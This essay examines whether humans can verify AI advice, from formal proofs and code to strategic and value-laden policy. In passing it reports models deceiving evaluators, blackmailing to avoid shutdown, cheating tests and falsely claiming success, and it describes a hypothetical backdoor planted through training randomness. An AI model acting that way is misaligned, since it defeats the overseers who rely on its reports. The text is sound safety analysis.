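# The limits of human checking for strategic and value-laden AI advice

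## The claim that checking removes the need for trust

An AI advisor is an artificial intelligence system that recommends or analyses while a human decides and acts. A car's route planner, for example, ranks the possible routes, and the driver chooses one. A language model (a system trained on a large body of text to produce more text) becomes an advisor when a minister asks it to compare two tax plans. An autonomous AI system carries out its own choices, such as placing a trade or sending an order, without needing anyone's approval.

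Intelligence augmentation means building AI that strengthens human decision-makers instead of acting alone. People who favour it expect it to be safer, mostly because a person can refuse an AI advisor's bad recommendation before anything happens, whereas an autonomous system acts on its bad choices directly. They also argue that the person still decides according to her own goals, so nobody has to solve alignment first, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually intend.

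The obvious worry is that an advisor much more capable than the person it advises could steer her. Whoever picks the facts and options that reach a decision-maker has a large say in what she decides. The usual answer is that she need not trust the advisor, because she can check what it tells her before she acts. Call this the verifiability reply. To verify an output is to establish that it is correct by a test that does not depend on trusting its author. To trust is to act on an output because of beliefs about its author, when nobody has verified the output itself. Set out as an argument, the reply runs:

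1. A human decides.
2. She can check every output that she acts on.
3. She carries out the check.
4. An output that passes the check is safe to act on.

Therefore her safety does not depend on the advisor's motives.

"Motives" is shorthand here for whatever aims training has left in the system, if it has any. Nothing turns on whether it has feelings.

The argument works in some cases. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, described one in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). A theorem-proving engine takes a formal mathematical statement and returns a proof or a counterexample, and a separate, mechanical proof checker then checks the result. A malicious engine has no advantage over an honest one, because the checker rejects false proofs. All four premises hold, provided the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. The dispute is about how far they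 hold in other cases.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, from 2012, is a well-known early statement of the part of the reply that puts a human in charge. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. He complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows its user what the action is, what it would probably cause, and which other actions also scored well. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays a route that the driver may take, alter or ignore.

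A short commentary, *Tools versus agents*, illustrates the appeal of human checking with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI produces two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out. A tool would print both plans, and any reader would reject the first.

Much of Karnofsky's confidence, though, came from his view that a tool has no motivations, and so no reason to trick anyone. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he thought the user need not fear deliberate deception. This argument differs from the verifiability reply, which is meant to hold whatever the AI's motives are.

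Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). His most useful point is about how a tool explains its advice. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of move sequences, which no person can read. The programmers must therefore define what a good explanation is, and each simple definition fails in some cases. If the system scores explanations by how good the result will be, it may tell the user something false that leads her to the result it rates as good. If it scores them by how accurately the user foresees what will happen, a prediction can come true because the user believed it. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, hears that he will certainly die of it soon, and kills himself in despair, which ends the disease at no cost.

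Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the answers that matter most, such as a DNA sequence said to produce a protein that cures cancer. The example supports his point less than he wanted, because a laboratory can make the protein and examine it. But that experiment takes time and money, and reading the advisor's explanation cannot replace it.

Karnofsky later included the potential risks of advanced AI in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had earlier thought the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate for why experts seemed unworried. Since then, the idea of an advisor without motives has become harder to defend. Leike, by now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the early models shaped by heavy reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward) had shown worrying signs. He reported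 that OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations, and that most models of that generation would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. He also reported that simple interventions during 2025 had sharply reduced such behaviour. Even so, few people would now rest their safety on the absence of anything like a motive, so safety has to depend on checking.

### Leike's claim

In a 2022 essay, Leike defended OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do alignment research while people judged the results. He relied on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation". The automated researcher would not have to be fully aligned. People would have to mistrust its research anyway, he wrote, and "discard it if we can’t rigorously evaluate it". This is very nearly the verifiability reply, applied to alignment research.

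He offered evidence from many fields. Most computer scientists believe that there is a large class of formal problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Academic research was a harder case for his claim, and he supported it with figures from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours and four reviews together take about 12, yet two committees judging the same papers agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree about 62% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were correct, since both committees can miss the same flaw.

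Leike himself listed exceptions. For example, buyers cannot tell what is in a nutritional supplement without laboratory equipment, so low-quality products flood that market. He also warned that an input designed to deceive may be far harder to evaluate than an ordinary one.

Readers had already challenged Leike on this. Earlier in 2022, his post *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposed that people stop looking for a complete solution and build a system just good enough to help find better methods. In the discussion on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate on AI risk, one commenter made an argument that Leike would later repeat. If good alignment proposals were no easier to recognise than to produce, the commenter argued, people would be in trouble anyway, because nobody could be convinced by a good human proposal either. Another commenter replied that people would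 more likely be convinced too easily, by informal arguments that look good but hide a flaw. Formal proof would not solve this, the second commenter added, because somebody still has to argue informally that the formal concept matches what people care about. The commenter pointed to the histories of philosophy and cryptography.

The defender replied that recognising a good cipher is plainly easier than inventing one, and that recognising an attack on a cipher is easier than devising it. The same goes for good formalisms and good criticisms of them, the defender said, even though people often make mistakes. The objector replied with the example of AES, a standard encryption method. Most of the effort behind it went into learning which attacks a cipher must withstand, and perhaps a tenth went into designing AES with that knowledge. Even now, nobody can prove it secure.

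Both sides can be right here, because they are measuring different things. The defender compares checking with making. The objector asks whether checking is good enough to stake a decision on. A person may be a hundred times better at spotting a flawed design than at producing a sound one, and still approve the design that ruins her. Premise 4 needs checking to be good enough, and the comparison does not settle that. (Whether verification really is easier than generation, and for which outputs, is a question in its own right.)

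Leike gave up the strongest form of the claim in that thread. It would require that humans never accept a bad proposal, though they could reject many good ones, since a machine can always produce more. He thought this unlikely to be true in general, but left open that it might hold for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. He put his hopes in a weaker claim, that people with AI assistants can find flaws that people alone would miss. There was some evidence for this, as a model that wrote critiques had helped people find 50% more flaws. But the assistant is also an AI system, so a person who relies on it to find flaws needs some reason to trust it.

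The claim has held up best where researchers can measure success numerically. In 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working as automated researchers had found training methods that improved models' scores on safety benchmarks without loss of capability, and that these methods beat the ideas of experienced human researchers. For research closer to philosophy and futurism, Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, evaluation is harder and humans have a worse record. Leike's account in January 2026 fits that division, since his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which competent experts may disagree. He still expected people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher. But while in 2022 the model was something to mistrust, the aim he now stated was a model "that we trust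 more than ourselves" to do the research well.

### What training does to the check

Developers train today's models with the same kinds of checks that the verifiability reply relies on. In training on human approval, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Leike cites InstructGPT, OpenAI's early success with this method, which needed only about 50,000 comparisons. In training on automatic tests, a program marks each attempt, for example by running the code or comparing a sum with the known answer, and the training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that pass.

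Either way, a model can learn to score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, it can write a program that returns the expected answers for the few inputs in the test and fails on everything else. Leike says Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was prone to hacking its test cases. When the score comes from human approval, an answer can persuade the rater without being right, and in 2022 Leike expected that models would at some point learn to fool their evaluators.

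One LessWrong commenter used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the danger of selecting proposals by how promising they look. Suppose that, among all texts of a certain length, $2^{200}$ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and $2^{100}$ of these are correct. A process that selects only for looking promising will then find a correct proposal with probability $2^{100}/2^{200} = 2^{-100}$, which is effectively zero. It would need another 100 bits of selection for correctness, which further selection for appearance cannot provide. Longer review helps, but perhaps not enough. If five years of study by a top researcher cut the number of persuasive proposals to $2^{150}$, the chance would still be only $2^{-50}$.

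The calculation has an obvious weakness, which is that it would also count against human researchers, who do sometimes produce good work. A critic in the thread made this point and thought it more sensible to reason from experience of delegating work to unscrupulous people. The reply was that human proposals contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them to look secure while being insecure. Reviewers therefore rely on the human author's good faith, usually without noticing. If so, peer review among humans was never pure verification, and its success is poor evidence for premise 4 when the author is a machine with unknown motives. Another commenter suggested avoiding the selection pressure by training the model to imitate existing human research and never rewarding it for impressing a reviewer.

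### What would refute each premise

Premise 1, that a human decides, would fail if her decision were a formality. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition pushes human decisions towards becoming formalities. If human review takes up a share $h$ of the time a decision needs, then improving the software can make the whole process at most $1/h$ times as fast. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can at best double its speed this way, and a rival without an overseer faces no such limit. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, humans at first chose most of the moves, then picked among the engine's suggestions. By about 2007, on Gwern's account, games were increasingly decided by the humans' errors, including slips of the mouse. Evidence that people in charge almost never depart from the advice, or that organisations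 remove them because they are slow, would count against the premise.

Premise 2 is harder to test, because its defender can avoid any single counterexample by refusing to act on advice she cannot check. Leike accepts the consequence: when a model relies on an intuition for which it can give no evidence, people must discard the work, even if the model was right, and do the task themselves. But any version of the premise worth defending would be refuted by a large class of advice that people need and cannot verify within the decision window, the time between receiving advice and the last moment at which acting on it is useful. The leading candidate is strategic advice, which concerns choices that are uncertain, hard to reverse, and shape many later choices. Another is value-laden advice, whose correctness depends partly on what ought to be valued.

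Whether people carry out the checks available to them is an empirical question. To show that they sometimes don't, it would be enough to find competent people who had the means and time to check but accepted wrong answers unexamined. Gwern expects this to happen, and to get worse as the advisor improves, because users check a tool's output less once they trust it.

Evidence against premise 4 would be outputs that passed a competent check and still did harm. Leike gives two hypothetical cases. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the technique would find nothing wrong with the code. A new drug could pass human trials and still have side effects that appear too slowly for any trial to detect. Gwern credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that a tool's summary may leave out the one drawback its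 reader would have cared about, or present the suggestion in its most attractive light. The reader could verify every sentence of such a summary and still choose wrongly.

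## What makes an output checkable

The verifiability reply assumes that people can check what an advisor tells them, so a good deal depends on what a check requires. An output is checkable, for a particular person facing a particular decision, if it meets five conditions:

1. Criterion: competent people agree on what would make the output correct.
2. Time: the result of the check arrives within the decision window.
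3. Cost: checking the output takes less work than producing it.
4. Competence: the person, or somebody she can call on, is able to run the check.
5. Resistance: the check still catches errors when the author is trying to pass it.

A finished sudoku meets all five criteria. Everyone accepts the rules, and a child can check a grid in a minute even if it took an hour to fill. The check covers every row, column and box, so a dishonest author can't hide a mistake. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, also gives examples that fail. Adding two 900-digit numbers fails because the checker has to redo the sum. A novel diet fails because anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that benefits a general population.

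Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. A coding exercise becomes easy to check once somebody has written test cases that cover it well, and a competition problem once somebody has the answer key. People still have to do the work beforehand, and preparation doesn't help with a question that nobody has answered before.

The resistance condition applies even if the advisor has no hidden plan. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. That is one writer's experience, but developers' own tests support it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites results on impossible coding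 tasks, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A check that is good enough for a careless author may not be good enough for such systems.

### Certificates, and programs that halt

The belief that checking is easier than producing often comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a reasonably short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Formally, a problem $L$ is in NP if there are a polynomial $p$ and a polynomial-time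 checker $V$ such that

$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w)=1,$$

where $x$ is the particular case and $w$ is its certificate.

A logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables has $2^{100}$ possible assignments of values, about $10^{30}$. Every known method for deciding whether any of them makes the whole formula true sometimes requires something like a search through them. But a single pass through the formula shows whether a proposed assignment works. The belief about formal problems that Leike cited is that P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the practical example of multiplying two 1000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

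Certificates of this kind can show that an answer is yes, but may not exist when the answer is no. One assignment is enough to show that a formula can be true, but showing that it can't be true requires ruling out all $2^{100}$ assignments, and nobody knows of short evidence that would do this for every formula. Much advice has this harder form because it makes a claim about everything in a large set, such as "this plan contains no hidden danger" or "no other option is better".

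John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has objected that the appeal to NP is nearly circular, because NP consists by definition of problems whose answers are easy to check. If P and NP differ, it follows only that checking is easier than solving among those problems, which leaves open how many of the problems people care about are among them. His example of a problem outside NP is writing a program that halts (eventually stops running). This takes a single line, but no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. A user can run a program and wait, but if it is still going after a year, she doesn't know whether it will stop the next day.

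Several commenters answered that this compares two different jobs, because the person writing the program can pick an easy one, while the checker must handle any program at all. One of them gave the example of a customer who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can meet that request by making the pile twelve inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and a philosophical view of what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile instead. In the same way, a user who asked for a program that halts, and received one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, could ask for another. A different commenter wanted the program's author to supply a proof with it, so that the user could reject any pair whose proof was too hard to follow.

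Wentworth answered that an adversary will look for cases that fool the customer as well as her instruments, so that she never thinks of sending them back. He argued that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The commenter who gave the sand example replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. Besides, it is very hard to tell whether software has a security flaw, but fairly easy to confirm a correct report of one, if necessary by carrying out the attack.

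A third participant pointed out that confirming reported flaws one at a time never establishes that none is left, while the user wants to know that the code does exactly what she intended. This is again the difference between "yes" and "no" certificates. A meaningful chance of catching bad work is also a standard suited to work that is repeated and has tolerable losses. If a check catches a ruinous flaw 60% of the time, a person making a one-time decision still has a 40% chance of missing the flaw if there is one.

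### Rejecting whatever she cannot verify

The sand example supports Leike's rule of discarding whatever one can't verify. The rule works when a checkable substitute would do as well. Most websites follow a similar rule when they don't let visitors enter raw HTML, the language web pages are written in, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler notation instead, and visitors lose very little.

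Strategic questions often have no answer that a person can verify before acting on it. If a minister asks an AI how to deter an attack over the next ten years and rejects the answer because she can't verify it, she can ask again, but later answers will have the same defect. She will still be following some policy, whether she does nothing or acts on her own judgement or her officials', and she can't verify any of these before she has to decide either. Rejecting AI advice that can't be verified therefore means relying on people's unverified judgement instead.

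What she loses is the difference in quality between the two, and some invented numbers show how that depends on trust. Suppose her own judgement is right in 55 of every 100 such decisions. An advisor that is trying to help would be right in 70, and one that is steering her towards some other end would serve her in only 20. If she puts the probability that it is steering her at $q$, then following it beats her own judgement when

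$$70(1-q) + 20q > 55,$$

that is, when $q$ is below 0.3. She can't get $q$ by examining the advice, since it is a belief about the author. A person who always rejects has in effect acted as though $q$ were above 0.3, and if she is wrong she gives up 15 good decisions in every 100.

The rule's second weakness is that it applies only to outputs she knows she has failed to verify. If she checks an answer, misses the flaw and is satisfied, she has no reason to send it back.

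### Refrigerators, air conditioners and outsourced code

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth guessed that most of their disagreement comes from a small difference in belief, or "delta", which is that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy. Wentworth thought this would explain why Christiano expects people to be able to delegate alignment research to AI.

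Wentworth thinks that checking usually fails, even for household goods. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it bad in some way that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Companies have no reason to fix such flaws, because buyers don't notice them. He and Christiano had already argued about single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow air out of the house and so draw hot air in from outside. In *Preregistration*, an account of a test he planned, Wentworth reports that the American efficiency ratings put 80% of the weight on conditions in which it is only 3°F (1.6°C) warmer outside than in. One estimate he cites implies that a single-hose unit has roughly zero efficiency when the difference is 15°F (8.3°C). A buyer who compares the labels is therefore checking something other than how well the units work on a hot day.

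Wentworth gave harder cases in the discussion that followed. He couldn't write a test that only the best refrigerator for him, by his own long-term values, would pass. A formal proof wouldn't help, since he doesn't know those values well enough to spot a false assumption about them. In another case, a contractor sends back a large piece of code. To prove that it does what the client wants, somebody has to state what the client wants in a formal language, which Wentworth reckons takes at least as much work as writing the code. He also described a worker who makes one of the hundred parts a product needs. Even after the product fails, nobody can tell whether that worker's part was good without another expensive project.

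Critics thought he had changed the question from whether checking is easier than making to whether checking is easy. One said they could tell that a water bottle was watertight and that a pepper grinder ground pepper, but couldn't make either. Another wrote that hidden defects in a keyboard or a tupperware box matter to the argument only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. A third said the description didn't fit Christiano, who, according to this critic, considers hiring hard because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at a job. Christiano did not reply.

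Wentworth conceded that almost anything has some properties that are easy to check. But people can safely outsource only those properties, which seldom include everything that matters. He argued that with a powerful AI system, one property that is both necessary for survival and hard to check is enough to block delegation. His first candidate was whether the system is deceiving its overseers.

Neither side's shopping examples settle much about advice. Wentworth's make it plausible that hidden flaws are common, and his critics' show that people benefit from goods they can check only in part. Both can be true because someone who gets a sore neck from a bad chair can buy another. People acting on advice about choices that are hard to reverse don't have that protection. An engineer in the discussion listed technologies that looked good until they were built and sold, including zeppelins, supersonic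 airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil, and noted that the problems sometimes took decades to appear.

### Two ways to sort tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks by whether the input determines the answer. Let $X$ be what the model sees and $Y$ the target answer. The reliability ceiling is

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the input, and $I(X;Y)$ is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. Majumdar proves that no model, however large, can exceed the ceiling. The shortfall $1-R^*$ has two parts. One, $\delta_r$, comes from information that exists but is missing from the input. The other, $\delta_u$, comes from matters that have no fixed answer, such as taste.

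Suppose four answers to a question are equally likely, so $H(Y)$ is 2 bits, and the question as asked rules out two of them. Then $R^*$ is one half. If asking the user about her budget would settle which of the other two is right, the whole shortfall is $\delta_r$ and can be reduced to zero. If the choice between them is purely a matter of taste, the shortfall is $\delta_u$, and further information won't reduce it.

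This gives three classes of task. Fully verifiable tasks have no shortfall, and Majumdar's examples are formal proofs, arithmetic and code with complete specifications. Ideally verifiable tasks, such as factual questions, ambiguous code requests and medical diagnosis, have only the first kind of shortfall. Unverifiable tasks have some of the second kind, and Majumdar's examples are creative writing, culturally situated rhetoric and "open-ended advice".

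The scheme's class names suggest more than it measures, which weakens the verifiability reply. It measures whether a right answer exists and whether the available information determines it, which corresponds to the criterion condition, but it doesn't address the other four conditions. The rules of chess determine whether a given position is a forced win, but for most positions nobody can check the answer. A forecast about next year would count as ideally verifiable because next year's events will settle it, but that doesn't help someone who must act today. Majumdar also doesn't argue for putting advice in the third class. Some advice, such as which tax would raise more money, has a right answer that is merely hard to find.

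Researchers who study the supervision of AI more often place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues, who follow Leike here, define crisp tasks as those where people can verify success and experts reliably agree, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment. Their examples of fuzzy tasks, the opposite kind, run from identifying objects in a picture to deciding what a research paper implies. The first of these shows that a fuzzy task needn't be hard to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, and people recognise one at once. (The authors' main worry is a narrower group, tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and strategic advice raises that problem in full.)

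They also observe that tasks which look clear-cut contain many small judgement calls. An AI agent red-teaming a model (attacking it to find its faults) must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, how to interpret what happened and how to present the results. Someone could check that the agent's code runs correctly without learning whether those choices were sensible.

In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike says that the ground truth in these tasks is "out there somewhere" but usually out of reach, so people have to build proxies for it. One of his examples is whether a long series of actions by an AI agent harmed a human. That question may have a definite answer that nobody can find, whereas Majumdar's unverifiable tasks have no definite answer. Better tools could help with questions like Leike's but not with Majumdar's tasks.

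### Five outputs compared

The table applies the five conditions to five things an AI advisor might produce. A software patch is a small change to a program, usually to fix a fault. A deterrence policy is meant to discourage an adversary from attacking, for instance by threatening retaliation.

| Output | Criterion | Time | Cost | Competence | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one | Yes | Yes | Yes, a program runs the check | Yes, the checker rejects false proofs |
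| Software patch | Mostly: the fault is gone and nothing else broke | Yes for tests, but some faults appear later | Usually, less so for security | Yes, with a good programmer | Partly, since bad code can pass the tests |
| Three-month forecast | Yes, if the question is precise | Only if the decision can wait | Yes | Yes, anyone can look up the result | Yes, unless the author can affect the event |
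| Advice on a ten-year deterrence policy | Partly: peace, but at what price? | No | No, the only real test is to adopt it | Doubtful, experts disagree | Weak, a persuasive case is easy to make |
| Advice on which research programme to fund | Disputed | No, results take years | No, the test is to fund the work | Partly, and the experts often have a stake | Weak, for the same reason |

An output that fails one condition may not be checkable at all. The forecast does well on every condition except time, but meeting the others doesn't help if the decision is due next week. Even someone who can wait for the outcome learns less than she might expect, because a forecast that gave an event a 70% chance may have been a good one even if the event didn't happen.

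Some failures of checkability are easier to fix than others. Money can pay for competent checkers, and better tools can make checking easier. If a check needs more time, waiting solves the problem where waiting is possible. But if competent people disagree about what a successful deterrence policy would be, more money and time won't produce a check that all of them accept.

How checkable an output is also depends on who is asking and what is at stake. The owner of a hobby website can run a patch, see that the page loads and stop there. The same patch in a power station's control software needs to be checked for faults that ordinary tests would miss. Whether such checks exist is a separate question from how well people carry them out.

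### Verifier's law

Checkability also affects what AI systems become good at. Wei argues in his "verifier's law" that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five properties that make a task trainable: everyone agrees what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, check results closely track real quality, and solutions are easy to rank from worse to better.

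Reinforcement learning depends on scored attempts, so a model learns more when checks are faster and less noisy. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made much the same argument in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He focuses on how far an AI can "practise" a task, which requires that it can start again, make many attempts and get a reward for each. Wei's main example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons.

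Wei's requirements are stricter than those of a person making a decision, who may be content with a check that takes a week. That is far too slow for training. Three-month forecasts would be unworkable as a training task if scoring each attempt took three months, but developers can avoid the wait by using past questions whose answers are already known.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most benchmarks (standard tests developers use to compare models) have been easy to verify, and AI has so far solved most of them. But as Wei notes, a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks, and we can't use it to tell how much more slowly AI improves at them. The mechanism is a better argument for the law than this record.

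If the law is roughly right, AI systems will be much stronger at tasks that are easy to verify, a pattern Wei calls a jagged edge. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner asks where besides mathematics and coding developers can grade hard answers automatically, and how much gains in those areas carry over to others. The second question matters more for strategic advice, because developers cannot automatically grade a ten-year policy. If little carries over, a minister may consult a system that is excellent at proofs and mediocre at policy but may write equally fluently about both. If a lot carries over, the system may become a better strategist than anyone in her department, but neither she nor its developers will have a direct test that shows it.

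## How well people check proofs, code, sources and short-range forecasts

The verifiability reply is most likely to hold for proofs, code, references and short-range forecasts. Each comes close to meeting the five conditions for a checkable output, and people have built tools that do much of the checking. When checking still fails, it is usually because the check tests something slightly different from what the person wanted to know, or because nobody carries it out properly.

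### Proofs that a computer has checked

Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that accept a mathematical proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. But they check the theorem as written in a formal language, so a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what she intended.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI advisor to prove that its staffing rules never leave a ward with fewer than two nurses at night. The advisor proves in Lean that every rota that obeys the rules has at least two nurses on each ward at night. If two of the rules contradict each other, no rota can obey them all, and the theorem is true only because there are no rotas for it to apply to. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the hospital would learn nothing from it about whether its wards have enough nurses.

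OpenAI tested the method on a large scale in 2026. In early August it announced solutions to ten problems, each open for at least ten years. The repository held complete Lean proofs of all ten (Quartz, 2026). That is strong evidence that the theorems are true, but Lean doesn't check whether a result is new. Experts who read the accompanying paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without citing them properly. OpenAI's press release had said there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade.

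On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

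OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Press accounts disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. The seventeen manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but that includes only problems found almost immediately.

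Outside checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Another mathematician reported that a colleague could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had acknowledged in February that the correctness of such research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

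Later in October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so other mathematicians cannot check it yet.

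### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

A reader might assume that if Lean accepts the formal version of a paper, the paper itself must be right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why she shouldn't. They took a true theorem, that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x \ge -1$, and gave it a faulty proof. The correct factors are $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The faulty proof used $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals $-1$ at $x=0$, where $p(x)$ is actually 1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It found the correct factors and wrote a valid proof, which Lean accepted. A user who saw only that result would conclude that her own argument had been sound.

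Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof's conclusion is that solutions can become infinite in a finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the bound itself involves. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so its result is weaker, and its argument is somewhat different. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

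Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch between the paper's proof and the Lean proof, provided she has read the formal statement carefully. But it matters to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in her own work, because Lean never checked that lemma. The difference between checking a conclusion and checking the reasons for it also matters for advice, because people often want both from an advisor.

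Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than deciding whether programs halt. This doesn't prevent a careful author from writing a particular paper so that its formal version is easy to compare with the text.

### Reading a proof step by step

Someone has to read a proof to check it if no formal version exists. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how hard this is. Three AI models solved 80 recent mathematical olympiad problems, and the researchers kept 200 of the solutions. Expert annotators, most with advanced degrees, marked every step, using the official solutions as a reference. They judged 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake.

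The marking took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, including several rounds of review. One of the models needed at most 15 minutes to write a solution. People therefore took longer to check these proofs than the model took to write them, so the proofs fail the cost condition. An expert who didn't need to mark every step or have her marks reviewed would be faster, but she might not have an official solution to consult.

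The researchers then tested 29 AI models as checkers. The weaker ones approved almost everything. Judging from its published scores, Llama 3.3 70B, for example, passed about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. GPT-5, the strongest checker, caught roughly 79% of the wrong steps. In one case, a solution made a general claim but proved it for only one input. A fairly strong checker accepted the step, but the human annotators caught the mistake.

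The paper also tests whether verifying is easier than solving by having models mark their own solutions. For each solution, it compares the share of steps the model got right with the share it judged accurately. The second share was usually higher, which the authors find encouraging. But a model that labelled every step "correct" would score the same on both measures, because its labels would match the experts' only on the steps that were right. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving every step.

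Pandit and colleagues also found that the best checkers were roughly the models that were best at solving such problems. They suggest that some minimum ability to solve problems may be necessary for checking solutions, which is less encouraging for people who are weaker than their advisors. These were 2025 models, and newer ones will be better checkers, but using AI systems to review other AI systems' work has its own difficulties.

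### Code that passes its tests

Programmers check code mostly by running tests, but a program that passes them all can still give wrong results on inputs the tests don't cover. A program that does what its user wanted can also fail a bad test, such as one that requires particular wording in an error message.

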